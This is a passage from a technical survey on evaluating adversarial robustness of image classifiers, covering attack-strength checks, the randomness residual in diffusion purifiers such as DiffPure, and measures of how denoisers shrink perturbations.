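Räber and colleagues chose the attack with the lowest average accuracy for each codec and did not combine results by image. HiFiC's worst-case accuracy could therefore be below 11.83% even without new attacks. Adding an attack can lower worst-case accuracy but cannot raise it, so every variant should face the same number of serious attacks.

Random variants need a different rule, because the minimum would also count chance errors. A pipeline that classifies an image correctly with 95% probability on each draw would get through 100 independent draws without an error only 0.6% of the time, so a rule that counts any mistake as a break would almost always count the image as broken. For example, Räber and colleagues ran a PGD attack on a diffusion purifier, starting with 64 correctly classified images and checking the predictions after each of 100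 steps. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step.

For random defences, Croce and Hein choose the attack that does best on average over five runs for each image, and use 20 EOT samples per step. Choosing the perturbation on one set of draws and measuring accuracy on new ones is safer still, since a perturbation that does best on five draws may have done so partly by chance.

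### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

If an attack fails, the variant may be robust or the attack may be weak, and running the attack for longer does not always show which. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack directly by modifying the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the perturbation budget, then checking whether the attack finds one.

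The method keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, the evaluator creates some copies with small random perturbations and others with perturbations exactly at the limit ε. The network computes internal features for every copy, and the evaluator trains a new last layer to separate the two groups. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the new two-class model, because its perturbation is within ε and it receives a different label from the original image. If perfect separation is impossible, the evaluator skips that image.

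The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Eleven of the evaluations failed. For each of the 13 defences, a stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 points.

One failure involved a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken. The original attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed 96% of the cases in which an adversarial example was certain to exist. It missed them because an error in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error, increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, and obtained a perfect score. The corrected attack also lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

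The test's difficulty matters because random search will pass an easy one. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The evaluator then compares the attack with a random search that makes about as many attempts. If random search does nearly as well, passing the test means little. In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, for example, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

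The other flawed evaluation passed the test because its mistake lay outside the attack itself. It used the attack to push images away from the classifier's predicted label rather than from the true label. When the classifier had already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error and so raised the reported accuracy. The test could not detect this because its two-class model labels every original image correctly.

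In an ablation, the evaluator should run the test on each variant with that variant's own attack, keeping the transformation and denoiser in place. If the attack finds every planted example in the denoiser-only variant (a score of 1.0) but only half of them in the variant with both stages (0.5), any gain credited to the transformation is suspect. A random transformation requires an extra check, since a planted example may work on one draw and fail on the next. The evaluator can classify each planted example over many new draws and keep only images with at least one that still works reliably.

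## Separating randomness from denoising in diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier is random, so an attack that handles noise poorly will overstate the purifier's robustness, and evaluators can easily mistake this error for successful denoising. In the best-documented case, DiffPure, later attacks cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by about a third without any change to the defence.

### How later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy

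The original figure of 70.64% came from AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples per step. The attack needs the gradient of the whole pipeline, and ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so its memory use grows with the number of network evaluations. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This keeps memory use constant, but the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

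*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes two re-estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy. Lee and Kim (2023) found that approximate gradients had weakened the original attack. They used PGD with EOT and computed the full gradient directly, which lowered the estimate to 46.84%. Li and colleagues, who proposed a purifier called ADBM, also disputed the original evaluation and arrived at 45.83%.

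Liu and colleagues took measurements that help explain the lost accuracy. They computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest. They also found an error in AutoAttack's version for random defences. The code accepted a perturbation after a single wrong prediction, which one unlucky noise draw can cause. The same perturbation often failed on a new draw, so the reported accuracy was too high. Their corrected version tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy.

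| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (original evaluation) | 70.64 |
| AutoAttack, rerun with the original code | 62.11 |
| AutoAttack, rerun with the corrected code | 56.25 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 1 EOT sample | 69.04 |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 EOT samples | 55.96 |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 EOT samples | 48.93 |

The correction alone accounts for about 6 points, and averaging over ten draws instead of one accounts for 13. The fall from 70.64% to 62.11% is harder to attribute because the two evaluations used different test images and different gradients.

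The weak attack distorted the original ablation as well as the headline figure. Nie and colleagues had found that replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one lowered robust accuracy by 31 points. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact gradients, using a smaller network and 100 evaluations per image. Robust accuracy was 47.27% for the random version (DDPM) and 42.19% for the deterministic one (DDIM), a gap of 5 points. The deterministic versions scored about the same in both studies (39.86% and 42.19%), so the original attack was probably too weak mainly against the random one. However, part of the change in the gap may come from the difference in networks.

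### Giving the attacker the noise

An evaluator can remove the attacker's uncertainty about the noise by giving the attacker the exact draws that the purifier will use. Liu and Wei proposed this for diffusion purifiers, as did Liu and colleagues independently. The procedure below follows Liu and Wei.

1. Choose a base seed. Derive from it a separate seed for each image, each time step and each direction of the process.
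2. Reset the random-number generator to the right seed before every noise draw. The pipeline now gives the same output whenever it receives the same image.
3. Measure clean accuracy with these draws.
4. Run PGD through the pipeline, without EOT, and reset the seeds in the same way at every attack step.
5. Classify the finished adversarial image with the same seeds.
6. Repeat everything with other base seeds, and report the mean and the spread.

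Seeding once at the start of the attack is not enough, because each gradient calculation uses up random numbers and the next one would use different noise. Forward and reverse draws also need different seeds, or the purifier would add the same noise in both directions. Liu and Wei processed one image at a time. With larger batches, the evaluator has to make sure each image keeps the same noise when others leave the batch.

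The experiment used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 40 PGD steps and three base seeds. The purifier was a DDPM network with 100 forward and 100 reverse steps, placed before an ordinary classifier. Clean accuracy was 85.8% with fixed seeds and 86.0% without, so fixing the noise made little difference on unattacked images. Robust accuracy with fixed seeds was 23.7%.

These perturbations are largely specific to the random draws they were computed for. Liu and Wei computed perturbations for one set of draws and tested them on the same purifier with another set. Accuracy was 77.4%, so perturbations that lowered accuracy by 62 points under their own draws lowered it by less than 9 under new ones. On ImageNet, accuracy in the same test was 66.3%, a point or two below clean accuracy.

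### Which draws matter

Liu and colleagues divided the attacker's knowledge more finely. Their attacker always knows the weights of the purifier and classifier, and may also know the random draws in the forward process, the reverse process or both. DDIM's reverse process has no random draws, so an attacker who knows the forward noise knows all the randomness in the defence.

| Draws known to the attacker | DDPM, robust accuracy | DDIM, robust accuracy |
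|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27 | 42.19 |
| Forward only | 45.41 | Almost none left |
| Reverse only | 35.25 | Not applicable |
| Both | 16.80 | Not applicable |

The DDPM column is a four-way comparison whose two "stages" are keeping the forward draws secret and keeping the reverse draws secret. Keeping the forward draws secret adds 18.45 points if the attacker knows the reverse draws and 1.86 if not. Keeping the reverse draws secret adds 28.61 points if the attacker knows the forward draws and 12.02 if not. The interaction is −16.59 points, so the two kinds of secrecy overlap heavily. Either is enough to keep the attacker from finding the most damaging perturbation. Reporting only that revealing the forward draws lowers DDPM's robustness by about 2 points would understate their importance, since nearly all of DDIM's robustness depends on them.

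These results count against the idea that forward noise protects the classifier by washing out the perturbation. Liu and colleagues point out that if it did, DDPM and DDIM should respond similarly when the attacker learns the forward draws, since both add the same kind of noise. Instead, DDPM kept almost all its robustness, while DDIM lost almost all of it even though its noise was still in the image.

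The forward formula shows why. Once the attacker knows z, the term √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z is a constant, and an attacked image x + δ becomes

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √ᾱₜ · δ + constant

The forward process preserves the perturbation δ, apart from a scaling that Liu and Wei put at no more than about 10%. The convergence theorem of Nie and colleagues applies to distributions averaged over the noise. But for a known noise draw, the forward process is reversible, so it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked images unchanged. Forward noise can therefore hide a perturbation only from someone who doesn't know the noise.

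### The randomness residual

Liu and Wei express the same idea as a sum:

robust accuracy = fixed-seed accuracy + randomness residual

The residual is what the purifier gains because the attacker does not know the random draws. They call the fixed-seed term "bona fide" robustness and attribute the residual to gradient masking. Their DDPM purifier had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step, and subtracting the fixed-seed term of 23.7% leaves a residual of 48.2 points. Under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy was 59.3% and the residual is 35.6 points. The 12.6-point difference comes from the attack, since the purifier is the same in both cases, so authors who report a residual have to say which attack they used.

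The experiments of Liu and colleagues allow the same calculation for nearly the same purifier.

| Attack on the DDPM purifier | Liu and Wei | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one draw per step | 71.9 | 60.25 |
| PGD with EOT | 59.3 | 47.27 |
| PGD with known draws | 23.7 | 16.80 |
| Residual without EOT | 48.2 | 43.45 |
| Residual with EOT | 35.6 | 30.47 |

Every accuracy in the left-hand column is 7 to 12 points higher. The two groups used different classifiers, but step size is probably also a cause. Liu and Wei took 40 steps of a thirtieth of the budget each, barely enough for a pixel to cross the permitted range, while Liu and colleagues took 20 steps of a quarter of the budget. The fixed-seed figure of 23.7% is therefore an upper bound, like any other robust accuracy, and calling it "bona fide" overstates it. Fixing the seeds removes uncertainty about the noise, but the gradient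 still has to pass through 100 network evaluations, and long chains of operations can spoil gradients even when nothing is random, as Räber and colleagues found with repeated JPEG compression.

Two upper bounds go into the residual, and their errors work in opposite directions:

measured residual = value of secrecy + shortfall without the draws − shortfall with the draws

Here the value of secrecy is how much accuracy would drop if the best possible attacker learned the random draws. The estimate is the difference in accuracy between an attack that averages over draws and a fixed-seed attack that knows them. Too little averaging makes this estimate too high and a weak fixed-seed attack makes it too low, so both attacks need tuning before the difference means much.

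The ImageNet results illustrate the problem. Full gradients were too computationally demanding for Liu and Wei at that image size, so they used BPDA on 200 images at 4/255. Accuracy was 29.5% with known draws, 63.7% with unknown draws and 59.0% with unknown draws and EOT, which gives residuals of 34.2 points without EOT and 29.5 with it. But clean accuracy with unknown draws was only 67.2%, so the attack without EOT lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. In their original paper, Nie and colleagues lowered it to 40.93% at the same budget, with the same type of classifier and the same diffusion time, which would make the residual about 11 points. The attacks and test images differ, so 11 is not a reliable estimate either, but most of the 34 points may reflect a poor attack on the random version. A better attack with known draws would also lower the 29.5%, so the size of the residual on ImageNet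 is still unknown.

### Why averaging does not recover the lost ground

Liu and Wei regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack, since the attacker optimises against an average over noise draws but the defence classifies each image using a single draw. The mismatch is large because the noise causes about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as the perturbation does.

They measured the mismatch as the cosine similarity between two perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had an average similarity of 0.08. The similarity between an EOT perturbation and the one computed for the actual draws was 0.17. Averaging helped, but the EOT perturbation was still nearly at right angles to the most damaging direction.

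A simple geometric model relates this number to accuracy. Suppose that an image has one dangerous direction, and that the classifier fails as soon as a perturbation reaches a distance γ along it. A perturbation of length ε at cosine similarity ρ to that direction reaches a distance of ρε, so it succeeds when

ρ > γ / ε

In this model, the successful perturbations of a given length form a cap on a sphere, centred on the dangerous direction. An image that fails at a tenth of the budget is vulnerable to any perturbation whose similarity to that direction is above 0.1, which explains how a poorly aimed attack can still break many images. Liu and Wei tested the model on the bare classifier by gradually blending random perturbations into adversarial ones. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the blend, close to the sudden drop the model predicts. In the purifier,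 attacks more similar to the fixed-seed perturbation left a smaller residual. However, all the attacks without the draws had similarities below about 0.2, so there are no measurements between 0.2 and 1.

A rough calculation suggests how far more averaging could go. If the best perturbations for different draws are equally long and have a similarity of c to one another, then the average of m of them has a similarity to the best perturbation for a new draw of

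c / √( (1 + (m − 1) · c) / m )

As m grows, this approaches √c. With c = 0.08, the limit is about 0.29, well above the 0.17 that Liu and Wei measured and far below 1. The limit is only a rough guide, because PGD does not simply average finished perturbations and c varies between images. But it supports both sides of the dispute over the residual. A stronger averaging attack should break more images, and some images should still survive any attacker who has to guess the noise.

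### Removing the forward noise

With fixed seeds, researchers can also compare denoising procedures without the secrecy of the noise affecting the result. Liu and Wei tested three versions of their purifier at several depths, where the depth t is the time step from which the reverse process starts. "Reverse-only" skips the forward process, including both noise and scaling, and sends the image straight into the reverse process as if it were already noisy. It keeps the random reverse steps. DDIM adds forward noise but uses deterministic reverse steps.

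| Depth t | DDPM | Reverse-only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 23.7 | 34.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 | 35.3 | 43.0 | 15.6 |

At step 100, leaving out the forward process raised fixed-seed accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9% and clean accuracy from 85.5% to 87.2%. Reverse-only purification was ahead at every depth. Any robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise must therefore come from the reverse process, and forward noise reduces it.

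The reverse network is trained to remove more noise than a reverse-only image contains, so it may smooth away fine detail along with the perturbation. The reverse-only condition would then partly test heavier smoothing. The comparison also covers only an attacker who knows the random draws. Forward noise could still help against an attacker who doesn't, but keeping the forward draws secret in DDPM gave only a small gain, which suggests that forward noise would add little while the reverse draws stay secret.

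The gap between DDPM and DDIM is more surprising. Both had fixed noise, so neither had any secrets, yet DDPM scored 12.8 points higher at step 100. The equations for the reverse process offer an explanation. In continuous time, the random and deterministic versions are

random: dx = [ f − g² · s ] dt + g · dw

deterministic: dx = [ f − ½ · g² · s ] dt

The function f is a fixed drift, g sets the noise level, dw is fresh noise, and s is the network's estimate of the direction in which images become more probable. The random version applies the network's correction at twice the strength of the deterministic version and compensates by adding noise. The correction stays stronger even if the noise is revealed to the attacker. Switching from a random to a deterministic sampler, as Nie and colleagues did in their ablation, therefore changes both the denoising and the randomness, so the drop in accuracy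 does not measure the effect of either alone.

Liu and colleagues report a more closely controlled comparison using EDM, another diffusion design, which has a setting for how much noise the sampler adds during the reverse process. With 50 network evaluations in both cases, robust accuracy was 62.50% with the added noise and 60.45% without it. The denoising still differs between the two versions, because the network has to remove whatever noise the sampler adds. But the forward draws were secret in both, and a gain of only about 2 points fits the overlap found in DDPM.

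### A sweep that changes several things at once

Varying the number of reverse steps changes the amount of randomness as well as the amount of denoising. In Liu and colleagues' sweep from 5 to 100 network evaluations, the DDPM purifier's robust accuracy rose from 21.78% to 47.27%. The gain could come from more thorough denoising or from more randomness, since 100 steps involve twenty times as many random draws as 5.

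Neither conclusion follows, because clean accuracy also rose, from 49.51% to 85.94%. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy helps to separate out this rise, and DDIM provides a comparison without noise in the reverse process.

| Network evaluations | DDPM, robust as a share of clean | DDIM, clean / robust | DDIM, robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.0% | 89.65 / 42.19 | 47.1% |
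| 10 | 50.1% | 88.96 / 43.16 | 48.5% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 87.89 / 41.70 | 47.4% |
| 50 | 54.7% | 88.96 / 42.48 | 47.8% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 88.38 / 42.19 | 47.7% |

If DDPM's share had stayed at 44%, its robust accuracy with 100 evaluations would have been about 38%. By this division, 16 of the 25.5 points gained reflect better restoration of images in general, and 9.5 reflect greater resistance to attack. The share rises only between 5 and 20 evaluations. From 20 to 100, the number of random draws increases fivefold but the share does not rise, so the extra draws do not seem to make the attacker's task harder.

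DDIM's accuracy hardly changes with the number of steps, which suggests that dividing the same denoising into more steps has little effect on robustness by itself. Randomness could explain why DDPM's accuracy does rise, as Liu and colleagues mention, but they also note that DDPM restores images poorly when it skips steps. DDIM doesn't have that weakness, so it cannot serve as a control for it. Repeating the DDPM sweep with known draws would be more informative. A rise in fixed-seed accuracy with the number of steps would mean that the purifier was getting better at countering perturbations, while a rise in the residual alone would mean that the gain came from keeping the draws secret.

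Liu and colleagues applied this test to their fine-tuned purifiers. These were also more robust than the originals when the attacker knew all the random draws, most noticeably with few evaluations. The gain from fine-tuning therefore can't have come only from making the gradients harder to average.

### Whether secret noise counts as protection

The usual white-box threat model lets a defender keep new noise secret, so a residual of 30 points or more does not by itself show that the robustness is illusory. Fixed-seed evaluation removes this secrecy. It is useful for studying what the denoiser does, but few systems would face an attacker who knows the noise in advance.

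Liu and colleagues argue that the protection is real even when the attacker has considerable information. They gave an attacker 128 possible sets of draws and averaged the gradients over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the classifier's loss only moderately, whereas a perturbation made for one known set raised it sharply. They conclude that no single direction is harmful for every draw. The attack took just one gradient step, on 128 images, so a longer search might find a perturbation that works better across the sets. Still, the result is consistent with the low similarity Liu and Wei measured between perturbations.

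The opposing argument is that each increase in averaging has reduced the residual. Liu and colleagues obtained the following robust accuracies for the DDPM purifier at 8/255.

| PGD steps × EOT samples | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy | Excess over the fixed-seed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 60.25 | 43.45 |
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 47.27 | 30.47 |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 41.02 | 24.22 |

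The last row understates the residual because the fixed-seed attack was not also run for longer. Accuracy is falling more slowly as computation increases, by 13 points for the first tenfold increase and 6 for a further twentyfold increase. On ImageNet, the same lengthening of the attack, from 200 to 4,000 gradients, lowered accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31%, and the results don't yet show where the decline would stop. That evaluation took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images. The computation required is an obstacle for some attackers, but a claim that relies on this obstacle should state how much computation is needed, because computation becomes cheaper and a determined attacker may need to break only one image.

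Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could know the draws in practice by learning the seed of the system's random-number generator. A service that fixes its seed for reproducibility loses the residual entirely. An attacker who can submit the same image many times needs only one draw on which the attack succeeds, so robust accuracy measured with one draw per image does not cover repeated attempts.

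The residual might not survive if the defender took a vote over many draws, because the pipeline would then be close to the average purifier, which is what EOT attacks. Voting would correct some random mistakes, but it would also shrink the mismatch that weakens EOT. An evaluator should therefore measure the residual on the system as its users would run it, with the same number of votes.

The most informative report gives fixed-seed accuracy, accuracy under the strongest averaging attack, and the number of gradients used for each. Readers who assume the attacker doesn't know the noise can then use the higher accuracy, provided that it has stopped falling as the attack uses more gradients. Those interested in what the denoiser removes can use the lower one.

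### The case for more noise

If randomness provides much of the protection, adding more of it might improve robustness. Liu and colleagues tried this by giving DiffPure a "corrector", an extra sampling procedure that increases the noise in the reverse process. Robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 59.77% under the ℓ∞ attack but fell slightly under the ℓ2 attack, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. They had predicted the ℓ∞ gain, reasoning that an attacker needs more EOT samples to average out noisier gradients. But the attack used ten samples for both versions, so some of the 3.8-point gain may disappear against an attacker who uses more.

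*NADD*, the 2026 proposal, makes a broader argument for noise. It observes that existing purifiers add little forward noise in order to preserve the content of the image, and it regards this caution as a limit on their robustness. Its system adds much more noise in the forward process and introduces further noise during the reverse process. To prevent the image from drifting into another class, it repeatedly corrects the sample so that the purified image x̂ stays at a moderate distance from the input x:

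κ_min < distance(x̂, x) < κ_max

The upper limit preserves the content. The lower limit is needed because images very close to an attacked image are likely to belong to the wrong class. Together the limits define a ring around the input, hence the name "ring proximity correction". A schedule sets how the correction changes over the reverse process.

*NADD* reports a gain of about 2 points over the best earlier result on ImageNet and says that it does not rely on gradient obfuscation. It builds on EDM and needs only 29 steps on ImageNet, few enough for an attacker to backpropagate through the whole process without approximation. Exact gradients do not remove the randomness, however, and the paper conjectures that extra noise is important for "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on the diffusion model's estimates. The noise would no longer deceive an attacker who knew the random draws,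 so the part of the gain that comes from this deception belongs to the residual.

Liu and Wei's results partly support the proposal. Fixed-seed accuracy for DDPM rose from 0.1% to 35.3% as the depth increased from 10 to 150, so going further into the diffusion process helps even against an attacker who knows every random draw. But it rose from 0.6% to 43.0% in the reverse-only version, which adds no forward noise at any depth. In those experiments, the benefit came from the longer reverse process that usually accompanies more noise. Whether the same holds for *NADD* depends on its ring correction, which the DDPM purifier lacked. Researchers could test this by running *NADD* at several noise levels with the random draws known to the attacker, then repeating the runs without forward noise but with the correction in place.

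## Measuring what each stage does to the perturbation

Robust accuracy measures only whether the final label is right. A stage can keep the label right by shrinking the perturbation, by turning the perturbation into something the classifier ignores, or by obstructing the attack. Comparing images before and after each stage helps distinguish these effects, but only if the evaluator compares the right pair of images.

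Let f be one stage, or several in a row, with any random draws held fixed. If x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, the difference between the output and the original splits exactly into two parts:

f(x + δ) − x = [ f(x) − x ] + [ f(x + δ) − f(x) ]

The first bracket is the side effect, the change the stage makes to an unattacked image. The second is the surviving perturbation. Many papers report only the total, and the side effect is often much larger than the surviving perturbation.

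### Distance to the clean image

Nie and colleagues described DiffPure as recovering clean images from attacked ones, which implies that purification moves an image closer to the original. Liu and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255. They measured ℓ2 distance, ℓ∞ distance (the largest change to any pixel value) and structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The last column repeats the fixed-seed accuracies at step 100.

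| Purifier | ℓ2 distance, before → after | Largest pixel change | SSIM | Fixed-seed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 | 23.7 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 | 34.9 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 | 10.9 |

All three purifiers moved the image further from the original and made it less similar to it. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7. So diffusion purification does not work by bringing the image closer to the original, at least at the usual budgets.

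The measured effect of denoising depends on the starting point. In DDPM, forward noise raised the distance from 1.08 to 8.98, and the reverse process lowered it to 3.65. A researcher who measured only across the reverse process would find a 59% reduction and might credit the denoiser with removing the attack, when most of what it removed was noise that the purifier had added.

The distances don't show whether the perturbation survived. When Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, the image still ended up 3.60 from the original, so nearly all of the final distance is a side effect of purification. DDIM's output was the closest to the original and the most similar to it, yet DDIM was the least robust of the three methods with fixed seeds. Purification brought images closer to the original only when the random noise had moved them more than about 4 away, roughly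 four times the size of the usual attack. For example, it reduced an initial distance of 16.1 to 9.3.

Simple transformations show the same mismatch between image quality and robustness. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) applied blurring, JPEG compression and four other transformations to 500 images attacked with FGSM, and measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio. For ResNet-50, cutting colour depth to 4 bits lowered the quality of the attacked images from 51.2 to 34.4 decibels, or roughly seven times as much pixel error, but gave the highest robust accuracy, 52.2%. JPEG compression kept quality higher, at 38.3 decibels, but robust accuracy was only 22.1%.

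Across settings, the rank correlation between quality and robust accuracy was −0.31 for ResNet-50 (p = 0.28) and 0.09 for the smaller MobileNetV2 (p = 0.76). These results are too weak to support Mukta and colleagues' claim that they statistically disprove quality as a proxy. The p-values correspond to 14 settings per network, and with so few, a correlation of −0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to +0.3. The attacks were also designed without regard to the defence. The individual cases are better evidence because they show directly that the transformation with more pixel error can be more robust.

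### Comparing sets of images and their meaning

A purifier might make attacked images look like natural images in general without restoring each original. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures this general resemblance by comparing the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. Liu and Wei found that purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images, which is consistent with the convergence theorem of Nie and colleagues.

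However, FID did not track robustness. Extending reverse-only purification from step 20 to step 150 worsened FID from 0.150 to 0.201 but raised fixed-seed accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0%. One reason may be that FID does not depend on which purified image belongs to which original, so a purifier could get a perfect score even if it turned every cat into a convincing dog and vice versa.

They also measured distance in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which does compare each image with its own original. DDPM reduced this distance by 0.0285 at step 10, where it gave almost no fixed-seed robustness, and increased it by 0.0330 at step 150, where fixed-seed accuracy was 35.3%. Apparently protection can improve even when what the image seems to depict changes, provided the classifier still gives the right label.

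### Compression rate

The surviving perturbation is a more direct measure. Liu and Wei divide its length by the length of the original perturbation to get the compression rate:

compression rate = ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ δ ‖

A rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the perturbation's length survives. The random draws must be the same in both terms. DDPM shrank a neighbourhood of randomly perturbed images from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241 with fixed draws, but the radius grew to 3.282 with new draws each time. An evaluator who forgot to fix the seeds would conclude that the purifier enlarges perturbations.

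Liu and Wei averaged the compression rate over random perturbations and compared it with fixed-seed accuracy for three samplers at five depths. The table shows ten of these fifteen settings, ordered by compression rate.

| Purifier and depth | Compression rate | Fixed-seed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-only, 150 | 0.177 | 43.0 |
| Reverse-only, 100 | 0.195 | 34.9 |
| DDPM, 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |
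| DDPM, 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| DDIM, 150 | 0.241 | 15.6 |
| Reverse-only, 50 | 0.248 | 18.5 |
| DDIM, 100 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| DDPM, 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| DDIM, 50 | 0.364 | 2.2 |
| DDIM, 10 | 0.641 | 0.1 |

Across the fifteen settings, only two neighbouring pairs are out of order, and the samplers fall on roughly the same curve. A simple explanation is that, with a compression rate of 0.231, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the classifier's input only about as far as a budget of 1.8/255 would allow without a purifier. The attack fails if the nearest misclassified image is further away than that.

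Liu and Wei used this reasoning to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the bare classifier could withstand around each purified clean image, then counted the images for which this was at least as large as the compressed budget. The predictions at step 100 were 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for reverse-only and 10.6% for DDIM, all within 6 points of the accuracies in the table.

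Forward noising with known draws shrinks a perturbation by only about 10%, so the reverse process must multiply its length by roughly 0.25 to reach the total compression rate of 0.231. The learned denoiser therefore does nearly all of the shrinking.

The shrinking is uneven, however. Liu and Wei illustrate this with data from a normal distribution, where each step moves a point towards the mean. In a direction where the data have variance σ², a step of size h gives

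compression rate = 1 − h / σ²

With a hypothetical step size of 0.01, ten steps leave 90% of a perturbation along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.1% along a direction with variance 0.02. A purifier similarly suppresses patterns that are rare in natural images and preserves those that resemble natural variation. Random noise consists almost entirely of rare patterns, but an attacker can search for patterns that survive purification. This may be why two of the three predictions were too high. An evaluator should therefore compute the rate for the attack's perturbations as well as for random ones.

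The average rate takes little computation to measure because it needs no gradients. It stayed between 0.230 and 0.239 for random perturbations of up to 16/255. But the rate means little without clean accuracy, because a purifier that returned the same grey square for every image would have a perfect compression rate of zero and leave the classifier unable to tell the images apart.

The relation is also less certain outside CIFAR-10. For DDPM on ImageNet, Liu and Wei predict 42.2% accuracy, although their fixed-seed attack had already lowered accuracy to 29.5% on what seems to be the same purifier. The settings may not match, since clean accuracy differed between the two measurements (73.6% and 68.5%). Still, the prediction needs testing before it replaces an attack.

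### Small errors that grow inside the classifier

Even measuring the surviving perturbation in pixels may not show how much harm it can do. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, ran into this problem when they trained two denoisers on attacked ImageNet photographs to minimise pixel error. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a small code, and the other was a U-Net, which has side connections that carry fine detail past this bottleneck. Each cell gives the average pixel error and the accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier.

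| Test images | No denoiser | Autoencoder | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 / 76.7% | 0.0360 / 58.3% | 0.0150 / 75.3% |
| Attacked on the same classifier, 4/255 | 0.0177 / 14.5% | 0.0359 / 51.4% | 0.0140 / 20.0% |
| Attacked on the same classifier, 16/255 | 0.0437 / 14.4% | 0.0360 / 36.7% | 0.0164 / 13.8% |
| Attacked on another classifier, 16/255 | 0.0451 / 41.0% | 0.0369 / 48.8% | 0.0181 / 55.7% |

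At 16/255, the U-Net reduced pixel error by 62%, but accuracy fell slightly. At 4/255, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error and more than tripled the accuracy. Its error was almost the same on clean and attacked images, so most of the error was distortion the autoencoder itself introduced. It had probably discarded much of the perturbation along with the image detail it could not store. The ranking reversed for perturbations computed on another classifier, where the U-Net did better on both pixel error and accuracy.

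To find where the remaining error did its damage, Liao and colleagues followed it through the classifier. If fₗ(x) is the activity at layer l and x̂ the denoised image, the relative error at that layer is

Eₗ = ‖ fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x) ‖ / ‖ fₗ(x) ‖

On 30 images attacked at 16/255, the U-Net denoiser made the perturbation much smaller but removed little of its effect. The remaining error was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to the error from the undefended attack and far above that from random noise.

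Liao and colleagues then trained the same U-Net to match the classifier's raw class scores on the clean image instead of its pixels. Accuracy on images attacked using that classifier rose from 20.0% to 75.2% at 4/255 and from 13.8% to 69.2% at 16/255. The architecture and training images were the same, so the gain comes from the training objective. Relative error at the top layer fell to about the level produced by random noise, but the output had more pixel error than the attacked image. The researchers concluded that their guided denoiser removes some of the perturbation and adds a helpful one.

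The low error at the top layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the denoiser was trained to minimise that error. The attacks also did not account for the denoiser, and accuracy fell to 0% against attacks that did. Feature errors, like accuracy, should be measured under an attack designed for the whole variant. Top-layer error also adds little to an accuracy table, since the top layer almost determines the label. The growth in error across earlier layers is more informative because it shows whether the denoiser left a small perturbation that the classifier amplifies, or a large one.

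It is unclear whether the features must come from the defended classifier. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, used features from a separate network, VGG-16, to train a small autoencoder. With this autoencoder, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 38.5%, compared with 42.2% listed for the guided denoiser. But the two denoisers also differed in architecture, and a test by Liao and colleagues suggests that the source of the features matters little. With a ResNet classifier at 16/255, accuracy was 71.7% with a denoiser guided by Inception v3 and 72.9% with one guided by the ResNet.

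### Removing parts of the perturbation directly

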